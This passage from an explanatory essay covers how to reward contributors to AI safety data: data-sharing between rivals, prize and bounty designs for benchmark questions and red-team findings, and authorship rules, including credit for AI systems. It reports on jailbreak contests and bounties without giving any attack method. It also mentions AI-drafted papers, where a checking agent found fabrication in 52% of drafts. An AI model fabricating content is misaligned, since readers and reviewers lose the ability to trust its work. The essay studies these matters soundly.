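The models so far assume that members don't mind how much the others gain. This may be nearly true of university groups studying different populations, but it isn't true of companies selling rival chatbots. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, find that sharing data becomes more attractive to rivals when their products are less alike and when the learning task is harder.

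Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that compete on model quality. A firm's profit is its share of customers multiplied by its precision, the chance that a customer accepts what it offers. Suppose two firms have precisions of 0.8 and 0.6, either would reach 0.9 if it had all the data, and customers divide between them in proportion to precision.

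| Arrangement | Larger firm's precision | Smaller firm's precision | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.457 | 0.257 |
| Full sharing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Equal gain | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.514 | 0.289 |

Full sharing produces the most total profit, but the larger firm loses by it and would refuse. Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose contracts that raise every firm's profit by the same proportion, here 12.5%, and leave their relative market shares unchanged. These contracts get the larger firm to agree, but only by keeping the smaller firm's model much worse than the data allow, which for safety data is the same problem as before.

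Rivalry probably matters more for some kinds of data than for others. Preference data can make a chatbot more pleasant to use and win customers, so companies have a commercial reason not to share it. A report of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models gives a rival much less of an advantage, and companies have a reason to share it because an accident at one could damage trust in all of them. But sharing the report may reveal a weakness in the company's own product. The participation costs in Hasan's model could include this risk, as could the cost per data point in the model that Karimireddy and colleagues use.

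Some of the other assumptions fit reasonably well. Copying data is nearly free, members' users do differ, and a nonprofit consortium could act as the trusted organiser. Labelling costs are easy to estimate from hourly rates, although the cost of finding a new jailbreak isn't. Treating data points as interchangeable is acceptable for ratings from annotators who follow the same instructions, but it fails badly for red-team findings. One report of a severe, previously unknown flaw may add more to the pool than a thousand routine ones, yet a rule that counts data points would give the member who contributed it almost nothing in return.

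## Prizes and bounties for benchmark questions and red-team findings

Projects that want a rare contribution, such as a report of a severe new flaw or a question that no model can answer, usually offer cash for it. They hardly ever compute Shapley values. Most use one of three simpler rules, or a mixture:

- A tournament ranks contributors or their entries and pays fixed prizes to the highest.
- Fixed pay gives the same amount for every item the organisers accept.
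- A severity bounty pays more for a worse flaw, and pays only the first person to report it.

### Three testers and $19,000

Suppose a sponsor has $19,000 for the three flaws that Farah, Goran and Hana found, or $1,000 per point of severity. As before, all three testers found the worst flaw (severity 9), Farah and Goran found the second (6), and only Hana found the third (4). Farah was the first to report each of the flaws she found. The tournament ranks testers by the total severity of the flaws they found, breaks ties by speed, and has prizes of $12,000, $5,000 and $2,000. The table (in thousands of dollars) has two rows for fixed pay, one where the organisers accept duplicates and one where they don't.

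| Rule | Farah | Goran | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division among finders | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Tournament | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Fixed pay for every valid report | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Fixed pay for the first report of each flaw | 12.7 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Severity bounty for the first reporter | 15 | 0 | 4 |

Goran found exactly what Farah found, but the bounty pays him nothing. If he had filed both reports an hour before hers, he would have received the $15,000 and she would have received nothing. In the tournament, filing that early would have moved $7,000 from her to him. Hana does badly in the tournament even though only she found the third flaw, because the ranking doesn't account for overlap.

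The bounty looks better over many flaws. If luck alone decides who files first, each of a flaw's finders has the same chance of collecting the money, so the average payments are $6,000, $6,000 and $7,000, the same as under equal division. But the bounty is riskier. If the two races to file are independent, Farah's pay has a standard deviation of about $5,200 around her average of $6,000. That risk is manageable for someone who files a hundred reports a year, but not for a volunteer who files two. Speed also isn't all luck. A full-time tester with automated tools will win most races, so part-time testers will earn much less than they would under equal division.

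Sponsors have decent reasons to pay only the first person to report a flaw. They want to hear about it early, and nobody can profit by resubmitting their own finding from a second account. But learning of a flaw an hour sooner is rarely worth $15,000, and racing to be first encourages people to file before they understand what they have found.

A fixed fee per finding avoids the race but rewards volume. If the fee is $500 and a tester can find a trivial flaw in one hour or a severe one in twenty, the trivial flaws pay $500 an hour and the severe ones pay $25. A $10,000 bounty for the severe flaw makes the hourly rates equal, provided that the judges can agree on what is severe.

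The rules also put the financial risk on different people. A tournament costs the sponsor $19,000 even if the testers find only trivial flaws. A bounty programme's cost depends on the number of flaws, which the sponsor doesn't know.

### What Humanity's Last Exam offered

Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark of expert questions, used all three rules at different stages. Its organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the training-data supplier Scale AI, set out the terms in Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024). They split the $500,000 prize pool equally between the top 50 questions, at $5,000 each, and the next 500, at $500 each.

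Everyone with at least one accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. This was a kind of fixed reward, but it also favored volume, since writers with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list.

The organisers judged the entries themselves, and their decisions were final. They barred Scale AI's employees and contractors from winning. They could reward a question's novelty relative to other entries as well as its quality, a sensible way to avoid paying twice for the same idea. But the difference between 50th and 51st place was $4,500, and no judge can rank questions on subjects as different as Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy precisely enough to justify that gap.

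The numbers come from Scale AI and a later journal article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the two organisations and a consortium of contributors.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | More than 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated them and went to reviewers | About 13,000 |
| Candidates left after expert review | About 6,000 |
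| Public questions at first release | 3,000 |
| Public questions in the final set | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had memorised the public answers, and its writers could win prizes and authorship too.

The prizes were generous for winners, but the average pay per question was low. Dividing the pool by the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers gives about $38 each. If a question took five hours to write, that is less than $8 an hour, while Community Alignment's annotators earned at least $28 an hour. Experts with strong questions could expect more than the average, but at most 550 questions won anything. Authorship and the fun of beating a machine probably did more than the prizes to attract most of the writers. The organisers credit the combination of prizes and authorship, but they had no contest without prizes for comparison.

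### A wrong answer also defeats a model

A question could go to a reviewer only after several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, had failed it. Failing meant getting an exact-answer question wrong or doing worse on average than random guessing on a multiple-choice question.

A question can pass this test because it is hard, or because its answer key is wrong. Suppose writers produce 2,000 questions and 100 of them (5%) have wrong keys. Of those 100, 95 defeat the models. Of the 1,900 sound questions, 15% do, which is 285. The screening passes 380 questions, and 95 of them, or 25%, have wrong keys. These rates are invented, but the share that passes, 19%, is close to the real one. In general, if e is the share of questions with wrong keys, and w and s are the chances that wrong and sound questions pass, the share of wrong keys after screening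 is

ew / [ew + (1 − e)s].

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models fail on only 5% of the sound questions, 95 sound questions reach the reviewers along with the 95 wrong ones, so half of the questions under review are wrong.

The multiple-choice test favours errors even more. With five options, models that are guessing will choose the keyed answer about 20% of the time, so a question that merely baffles them may not pass. If the key is wrong, models that know the subject will keep choosing the true answer and score close to zero, so the question passes. Trick questions pass for the same reason.

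Writers could also revise a question and try again. The guidelines encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changing the number of answer choices. That is reasonable, but each further attempt gives an honest writer another chance to introduce a mistake, and a mistake makes the question more likely to pass the screening.

So the benchmark's accuracy depended on the human reviewers. They had graduate degrees and gave each question one to three reviews in a first round, after which organisers and reviewers chose the final set. But Phan and colleagues explain that, under the instructions, reviewers were not expected to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. Few questions that every leading model had just answered wrongly can have been that quick to check. If the reviewers caught half of the wrong keys in the example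 and rejected no sound questions, about 14% of the accepted questions would still have wrong keys.

A newer contest has a similar incentive. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). A three-week contest offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Wrong answer keys should be less of a danger here because a reviewer can check an everyday answer in a minute, but ambiguous wording may be more of a danger.

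### Paying for corrections

After the first release of Humanity's Last Exam, its organisers ran a bounty for errors in the benchmark until March 21, 2025. Under the terms that Scale AI published, they considered reports in the order they arrived and rewarded only the first report of each error. They excluded errors they already knew about and paid only for major errors, not typos. Anyone who posted an error publicly was disqualified.

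The terms specified no reward amounts, guaranteed no reward "regardless of severity or impact", and let the organisers reduce or revoke a reward at any time for any reason. The organisers did promise to publish a list of reported bugs, which would save people from working on errors that someone else had already reported. Parts of the terms seem to come from a software-security template, because they rule out flaws in third-party systems and "low-level informational disclosures", exclusions that make little sense for exam questions.

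The organisers also removed questions that models with web search could answer easily. Scale Labs says they replaced some of these with questions from a backup pool.

Many errors remained. Later in 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the biology and chemistry questions against published research, using human reviewers and its own AI tools. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

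The makers responded with their own checks. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a review aimed at subjects like those FutureHouse had examined. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

The 18% and the 29% don't necessarily conflict. An expert who disagrees with an answer may be mistaken, and "misleading" covers answers that a reviewer might let pass. But even 15.4% is about 385 of the 2,500 questions, which is a lot for a test meant to measure the strongest models. If all of those answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every other question correctly would score about 85%. If a model scored 70%, about half of its apparent failures would be errors in the benchmark.

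The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that is two fifths the size of the public set the prizes helped to produce. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes HLE-Diamond as 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, and gives it a tenth of the weight in the company's overall index of model ability.

The timing of the prizes made these problems harder to fix. Under the rules, winners would hear before the paper came out, so the organisers chose them before the bounty, the audit and the revisions. It would have been better to pay half of each prize on acceptance and the rest after a year of public checking. The organisers could also have paid for proper checks of the 550 winning questions. At $60 an hour, three hours on each would have cost $99,000, about a fifth of the prize pool.

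### Competitions for red-teamers

Red-team findings are easier to verify than benchmark questions, because organisers can usually test whether an attack works by running it. Organisers have more difficulty deciding which successful attacks to reward.

The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, held in spring 2025, awarded prizes from a $171,800 pool based on the number of successful breaks, speed, and who broke a model first. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and that more than 60,000 succeeded, so the pool came to less than $3 per success.

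Splitting the money this way is a reasonable hedge. Prizes for the number of breaks keep people working after the obvious flaws have been found, but they credit someone ten times for one method that works on ten agents. That is fair if ten companies each need to know about the flaw, and excessive if the organisers mainly want new ideas. Prizes for first breaks reward new ideas, but none are left once every model has been broken. Speed prizes mostly favour people who are free when the contest opens.

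HackAPrompt, an earlier contest, shows how an arbitrary scoring rule can decide who wins. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) reports that more than 2,800 participants submitted over 600,000 prompts. The score for a level was difficulty × (10,000 − tokens in the prompt), with a bonus for succeeding against a particular model. On a level of difficulty 5, a 100-token prompt scored 49,500 and a 50-token prompt scored 49,750. That half-percent gap could decide who won a prize, but a company whose model has the flaw would hardly care about the prompt's length.

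The competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning also rewarded defence. Teams first built defences for a secret and then attacked each other's (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). Attackers got past every defence at least once. Even then, a tournament can reward the defence that held up best, while a bounty pays only for breaking defences.

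### Company bounties and machine-written reports

AI companies have tended to pay large bounties for a few severe flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its biology safety questions for GPT-5, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks.

Anthropic paid more prize money than it had offered for a public test of its safeguards in February 2025. The offer was $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with one universal jailbreak. Four people passed, and the company paid $55,000 in all, while a strict first-reporter rule would have cost it at most $30,000. The extra money looks well spent, because different routes past the same safeguard are different flaws, and the people who found them may take part again.

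Ordinary software bounties, the model for these programmes, also pay the first reproducible report and close later ones as duplicates. They now receive machine-written reports too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them AI-generated.

It isn't obvious that who or what wrote a report should matter. The company needs to fix a real flaw either way, and a rule against AI tools would exclude some of the best testers. However, AI has reduced the work of writing reports far more than the work of assessing them. If one report in twenty is valid and each takes an hour to assess at $60, the company spends $1,200 on assessment per valid report, more than twice a $500 bounty.

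A refundable deposit would help. Let B be the bounty, D the deposit that a tester loses if the report is invalid, and p the tester's own estimate that it is valid. Ignoring the time it takes to write, a report is worth filing only if

pB > (1 − p)D.

With a $500 bounty and a $25 deposit, someone who files machine-written guesses with a 2% chance of success expects to win $10 and forfeit $24.50 per report, so they give up. A tester with a 20% chance expects to win $100 and forfeit $20. But a deposit also discourages beginners, who can't yet tell a good report from a bad one. The engineer at DEF CON whose early reports failed might not have stayed if each had cost him money. Programmes could waive the deposit for a person's first few reports if they check identities.

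### Negative results, confirmation, review and upkeep

All three rules pay for finding something, so a tester who searches carefully and finds nothing earns nothing. Yet the result can be very informative. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of containing a certain kind of flaw, and a good search would find it 80% of the time. After one good search that finds nothing, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

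A developer deciding whether to release the model would pay to learn that a thorough search found nothing, but someone who barely looked will report the same result. An organiser can pay a fee for the search and hide a few known flaws in the system to see how many the tester finds. Competitions should also publish their failed attempts, because nobody can work out how often an attack fails without them. The agent challenge produced more than 1.7 million failed attempts.

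When a bounty pays only the first person to report a problem, nobody is paid for confirming it. This matters most for benchmark errors, because judges often can't tell who is right. Suppose that after one report there is a 60% chance that an answer key is wrong, and that a second expert would agree with the report 80% of the time if the key is wrong and 20% of the time if it is right. The second expert's agreement would raise the chance that the key is wrong to about 86%. Under the Humanity's Last Exam bounty, that expert would have got nothing. A programme could reserve, say, a fifth of each bounty for the first independent confirmation, but it would have to check that the confirmation didn't come from the first reporter's friend or second account.

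Review is the largest omission. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam went entirely to question writers. The organisers may have paid reviewers from other funds, but the published incentives all favoured writing another question over checking one. Spending an hour checking each of the 6,000 candidate questions would have cost $360,000 at $60 an hour. That is a large sum relative to the prize pool, but it would have been money better spent if it had left the benchmark with half as many questions and far fewer errors.

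Benchmark questions still need upkeep after the prizes end. FutureHouse did its audit after the error bounty had closed, and Zhai and colleagues later revised 1,143 of the questions for HLE-Verified. The original rules didn't provide for people who did this later work. Under the equal Shapley split between writer and repairer, whoever repaired a $5,000 question would be owed $2,500, but organisers are unlikely to ask a winner to return that money. If the organisers had held back a fifth of the pool at the start, they could have paid about $87 for each of the 1,143 revisions, more than twice the $38 that the pool offered, on average, for each question that reached the reviewers.

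## Who is named as an author

Humanity's Last Exam offered authorship as well as money, and one accepted question was enough to earn it. Whether that was too generous depends on what an author is supposed to have done. A paper can recognise people in three ways:

- Authorship puts a person's name under the title. It gives them credit for the paper and makes them answerable for it.
- An acknowledgement thanks a person for their help without making them answerable.
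- A contributorship statement records what each person did, sometimes with a standard list of roles such as CRediT.

Many papers use all three. Authorship causes most of the arguments, because careers depend on it and a person is either listed as an author or not.

### Four criteria that join credit to accountability

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* reserves authorship for people who meet all four of these criteria:

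1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

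Everyone who meets all four criteria should be an author, and the paper should acknowledge everyone else who helped. Raising money, supervising a group in a general way and editing the language are not enough on their own to make someone an author.

ICMJE requires that anyone who meets the first criterion get the chance to meet the others. Otherwise, a lead author could exclude a colleague by never showing them the draft, which would make them fail the second and third criteria. In a large project, authorship therefore depends mostly on the first criterion, where "substantially" is left undefined.

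Someone who wrote one of the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam supplied 0.04% of the test, which is hard to call a substantial contribution even if the question took days. The writer could still read the draft, approve it and promise to help resolve errors, and the other authors would know whom to ask because each question carries its writer's name. On a strict reading of ICMJE's criteria, though, the writer belongs among the acknowledged contributors. ICMJE also allows a group name under the title, with a note elsewhere on which members are authors and which are collaborators. MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, then lists each person in the right category. This suits question writers well because it gives them a searchable record without implying that a thousand people supervised the work.

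ICMJE counts acquiring data towards authorship, but it also lists "collected data" as an example of work to acknowledge. The difference has to lie in how much of the work a person did and how far they shaped it. A typical Community Alignment annotator supplied a tiny share of the comparisons and followed instructions, so a group acknowledgement seems right. Naming all 3,603 annotators would be difficult because ICMJE advises journals to require written permission from everyone a paper acknowledges, in case readers think those people endorse the conclusions. The experts who argued over what counts as harmful in the mental-health benchmark have a much better claim to authorship, because they helped decide what the benchmark measures.

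Whether a red-teamer qualifies as an author depends on the paper. The DEF CON participant who got OLMo to give legal advice would be a substantial contributor to a paper about that flaw, but the same finding would be one report out of 200 in a paper about the whole event. A tester who wants to stay anonymous can collect a bounty but can't be an author under ICMJE's criteria, because nobody could hold them accountable.

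The engineer who ran the evaluation has the strongest claim to authorship of the four. Running it produces the paper's data, and an engineer who also chose the settings and tracked down odd results has analysed the data too. The engineer may be the only person who can explain a mistake such as the permissive link between OLMo and its safety filter. If the paper thanks the engineer but doesn't name them as an author, that is most likely because nobody sent them the draft.

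The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* says these criteria are not always practical as research draws in more disciplines, and that papers often include "honorary" authors who don't meet them. The Council prefers a recommendation from Marcia McNutt and colleagues, which counts creating new software as a qualifying contribution and does not require every author to have worked on the text. This suits benchmarks better, because some of the people who do most of the work on them write none of the paper.

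### When anyone can join

ICMJE advises large groups to decide who will be an author before the work starts. Open projects can't do this, because nobody knows in advance who will contribute. One open project, ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research), studies how AI reasoning models work, including how to identify deceptive behaviour. Anyone can contribute through its public discussion boards, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*.

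ARBOR's policy, *Credit and authorship*, makes each project's owners responsible for the author list. They should include anyone who made a significant contribution to what appears in the paper, and be generous about what counts, though correcting a typo doesn't. Everyone should discuss authorship explicitly by the time writing starts, even if it feels awkward. If people disagree, several senior academics can advise.

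Most of the policy's substance is in its invented cases. In one, Professor Plum starts a project, records a page of notes and a few results, and forgets about it. Three months later an undergraduate sees how to continue, takes over as owner after talking to Plum, and does most of the experiments. The undergraduate becomes first author. Plum remains an author because his early ideas and results mattered, although he does little more than copyedit the paper. Copyediting does not count as critical review under the ICMJE criteria, so Plum would have to review the draft critically or be acknowledged instead of named as an author. ARBOR's approach is fairer to Plum, but it leaves the paper with an author who may not know whether the later experiments are sound.

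In another case, Martin asks when reasoning models switch between languages but doesn't want to investigate it himself. Three other people do, and they get excellent results. Martin adds encouraging comments and suggests a name for something they found. He gets an acknowledgement rather than authorship, partly because researchers already knew that models switch languages. An original question could count as conceiving the work.

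In the third case, two teams independently discover the same phenomenon. Plum notices and introduces them, and they write one stronger paper with several first authors. Plum gets "a hearty acknowledgment". Suppose each team's separate paper would be worth 1 and the joint paper, which requires Plum's introduction, is worth 3. He adds 1 if he joins after both teams and nothing otherwise, so his Shapley value is ⅓, a ninth of the total. An author list can't record a ninth, and leaving him off seems reasonable. Merging the papers also spares the teams a race to publish.

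Letting the owners decide is a weak point because they are usually authors themselves. Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, addresses this problem in *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019). He advises checking with everyone who could plausibly be an author, or who might feel they should be, before deciding anything. He also recommends labeling drafts "author order not finalized" and agreeing on a statement of who did what before discussing the order, because people find it easier to agree about work than about rank. If the group still can't agree, he suggests that someone neutral mediate. Olah also lists situations that call for extra care, such as merging projects, working with remote colleagues, and losing the history that shows who wrote the code.

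His most debatable advice is to err on the side of sharing credit, on the grounds that leaving out someone who deserves it often does more harm than including someone who doesn't. If leaving a person out wrongly is L times as bad as including them wrongly, and p is the chance that they deserve it, the group should include them whenever

p > 1 / (1 + L).

With L = 4, a 20% chance is enough to justify naming someone as an author. Olah adds that credit "isn't zero sum". This is nearly true for the twelfth name on a paper, but false for the first name and plainly false for a prize fund. The formula also leaves out a drawback of generosity, since readers wrongly expect each doubtful author to answer for the work. A contribution statement reduces this problem by showing how little an honorary author did.

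### The missing authors of code

Software leaves a public record of who worked on it, which researchers can compare with a paper's author list. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) linked 138,596 articles to their code on GitHub, where programmers share and edit software. About 94% of the articles came from Papers with Code, a site that mostly covered machine learning, so the sample is fairly close to alignment research.

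Matching authors to GitHub accounts was the hard part, because "J. Doe" on a paper may use an unrelated username. Two reviewers labelled 2,999 pairs of authors and accounts as the same person or not, and Brown and colleagues trained a language model on the labels. The model identified 95% of the true matches, and 93.8% of the matches it made were correct. In the part of the dataset they analysed, 6,529 articles (28.6%) had at least one account that had contributed code but matched no author.

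The true share could be lower. When the model fails to match an author to their own account, it counts that author as someone left off the paper. If a paper has three authors who wrote code and the model has a 5% chance of missing each, the chance that it misses at least one is about 14%. Wrong matches cause the opposite error by hiding people who were left out. A code contribution can also be a one-line fix that deserves no more than thanks. The figure still shows that leaving programmers off the list is common enough for a project to check its code history before it settles the authors, but it doesn't show that more than a quarter of papers left someone out unfairly.

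Named authors didn't gain much from writing code, either. Each additional coding author was associated with about 4.2% more citations, but the association was no longer statistically significant once Brown and colleagues controlled for field, article type and open access. First authors were the most likely to write code. Authors who coded more often tended to have a lower h-index (the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each), even among people with similar numbers of publications and similar usual positions in the author list. Coding may take time away from work that attracts citations, or people in less prominent posts may do more of the coding. Data like these can't separate the two explanations.

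### Why journals refuse AI authors

An AI system can now design an experiment, analyse the results and draft the paper, which meets much of the first two ICMJE criteria, but it fails the fourth, accountability for the work. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality, so the humans who submit the work are responsible for everything in it.

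ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors may not list or cite an AI system as an author, and they should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. They should disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgements. If they used AI to collect or analyse data or to make figures, they should explain how in the methods section.

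The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group drew up after a conference of mathematicians and other scholars, goes further and reserves credit as well as responsibility for humans. Its best argument is that models often return ideas from published work without citing it, so naming the model could hide the people who had the ideas. The declaration therefore asks authors to search for those sources and to state openly when they can't find them.

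*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes the other side and separates credit from legal responsibility. It argues that a system should get substantive credit if it produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. This is a sensible account of contribution, but the purpose of the credit is less clear. A system has no career to advance and no living to earn, so the practical benefit goes to readers, who learn where the idea came from. They can learn that from a good record of the work without the system being named as an author.

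### Recording what the system did

William Waites put such a record at the front of *Artificial Organisations* (2026), an AI-safety paper, so that readers would know from the start that AI had drafted it. The paper describes the Perseverance Composition Engine, a group of AI agents in which some write and others check, and that system composed the text from its own source code and the authors' notes. Waites designed the system, directed about 500 small composition projects, corrected errors and decided which insights mattered. He kept authorship for humans because only they can answer for the paper. Someone needs to answer for it, since the system's checking agent found fabrication in 52% of submitted drafts.

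A general statement like this can still leave unclear where each part came from. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a guide for information theorists, recommends describing AI's part in each main component. If AI supplied a key lemma (a smaller result used in a proof) and the authors checked it, the lemma is still AI-assisted, because checking it doesn't change its origin. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds that a paper should identify the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution, along with the model's version, instructions and settings. Naming the verifier is the most useful of the proposals for a red-team project, because a reader who doubts a finding knows whom to ask.

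Software can also record contributions as the work proceeds. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which people and AI agents divide up research tasks. Each task gets a file that links whoever did it to the output, the evidence, an audit result and a credit record, so credit doesn't depend on people's own accounts of what they did. Guo and colleagues tested the platform on one controlled example of producing a paper. This shows that the platform can produce these files, but not that contributors would think the credit fair.

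*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes Project Rachel, an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and received an invitation to review for a journal. The paper proposes a public identifier for AI contributors, which a human operator would have to link to their own ORCID, the standard identifier for researchers. If a paper turned out to contain invented data, anyone could trace the person responsible. But an operator who wants to pass off an AI as a person will not register it, so the scheme mainly helps people who already meant to be open.

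People who use AI in their research have reasons not to disclose it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite an experiment in which only about a fifth of the people who wrote with a language model mentioned it, and thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who didn't disclose it. They conclude that no rule requiring proof of human contribution can work, and that institutions should stop penalising disclosure and stop judging researchers by how many papers they publish. They are probably right about strangers' papers, but such a rule could work better within a project, where colleagues can log their AI use as they go and see each other's logs.

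An experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira raises a harder problem for the accountability criterion. They gave groups of AI agents a topic or a field but no scientific ideas, and within weeks had material for 45 potential papers in five areas of theory, including 22 complete drafts. They estimate that a full review would take months. Someone could sign all 45 without that review, but they write that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard".

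### Credit for what a model would not have written

If AI can produce a passable version of most documents, one option is to credit people only for what they add to that version. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to measure this, using what a language model writes from the task description alone as the baseline.

Their example is a reviewer who finds four specific flaws in a paper and asks a model to turn them into a full review. The model wrote nearly all the words, so a detector of AI text would flag the review, yet everything valuable in it came from her. The method therefore ignores the wording:

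1. A model writes a reference document from the task description alone.
2. The method extracts the content of both documents, for example as a list of claims.
3. The model rebuilds each document several times from its list, at the original length.
4. It measures how surprising each rebuilt version is to a model that has seen only the task description. Formally, the score is the average log-probability per token, and a lower score means more surprise.
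5. If the real document is still significantly more surprising than the reference, the method deletes some content from both lists and repeats steps 3 and 4.

The final score is 1 minus the fraction of content left when the difference disappears. If a review has ten claims and becomes ordinary once only four remain, it scores 0.6. A document that starts out no more surprising than the reference scores 0.

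Sharma and colleagues tested the method on news articles, peer reviews and essays. It separated documents built on human ideas from those a model had written from a generic task description, and the scores changed little after paraphrasing or translation. The method improves on detecting AI prose, and it would protect people who use a model to write in a second language.

This measure has a serious gap as a basis for rewards, because surprise isn't the same as value. A reviewer who invents a flaw that no model would think of could score as well as one who finds a real flaw, while a red-teamer who carefully confirms the jailbreak everyone expected would score badly. The measure is also a form of counterfactual credit, since it credits people only for what they add to what a model could produce alone. If a model alone would produce a report worth 60 and a person raises it to 70, the person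 gets credit for 10. When next year's model reaches 70 unaided, the same work earns nothing. That may be the right way to decide whom to hire next year, but it is a poor way to reward work already done.

### Crediting the person who directs or builds the system

If an AI did most of the thinking, the obvious human candidates for credit are the people who told it what to do and the people who made it.

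*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) collected conflicting opinions on whether a person who gives a problem to an AI is an inventor under patent law. One respondent reasoned that a lead engineer who gave an optimisation problem to her research team would be a co-inventor with them, and that she would still be an inventor if AI replaced the team. Another thought that neither a researcher who did not conceive the invention nor the AI can be its inventor, which leaves the invention without one.

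The engineer's case is persuasive if she framed the problem well and could recognise a good answer, but much weaker if anybody could have given the instruction. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked a model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The model made every mathematical choice and produced a major partial result. The staff member is much like ARBOR's Martin, who asked about something already well known, and an acknowledgement seems about right. The mathematicians who then read and condensed the argument have a better claim to authorship, because they can answer for the paper.

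Automated red-teaming usually falls between these cases. Someone has contributed to the design if they developed and tested the attack instructions, but not if they only typed "find flaws".

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects the builders of these systems to hold both responsibility and credit for the results, at least at first. There is some precedent in *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), which reports a proof discovered by a program called AutoMath and lists the program's developer as first author. A provenance note in the paper explains this. Builders can correct faults that affect every result, and crediting them encourages people to make good tools.

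But AutoMath is built on an existing language model, so the argument for crediting its builder could extend to the model's makers, and then to the people whose writing trained it. If they are all indispensable, adding each one reduces the others' Shapley values. Researchers have usually dealt with this by citing their tools, and Olah recommends citing software and datasets even when no paper describes them. Citation is enough for a general-purpose system, but a builder who adapts the system to the project and helps interpret its output is a collaborator and should be an author.

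Crediting builders by default would also favour a few large companies. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of an "unfair centralisation of credit and financial reward" if nobody records what people and AI each contributed. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow shows how this can happen. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by about ten thousand agents. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working towards the same result, extending earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress, and OpenAI denies that his prompts to its coding tool influenced it. Whichever account is right, a paper that credited only the system's maker would leave out people who had spent years on the problem.

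People who direct AI may also be treated unfairly. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument that someone who relies on AI can be fully blamed if the work is wrong but doesn't deserve equal praise if it is right. Authorship under the ICMJE criteria ties credit to responsibility, so it gives such a person either too much credit or too much responsibility. The simplest fix is to keep them as an author and state exactly what they did in the contribution statement.

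Suppose Priya spends a month developing attack instructions, an agent runs 10,000 attacks with them, and Omar checks the 40 apparent successes and rejects 15. Priya and Omar should both be authors, and the paper should describe Omar's checking as a separate contribution. The methods section should give the agent's version and instructions, and the paper should cite the company that built the agent. If nobody had checked the 40 apparent successes, nobody could honestly vouch for them, and the team should release them as unreviewed data.

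## Dividing credit among named contributors

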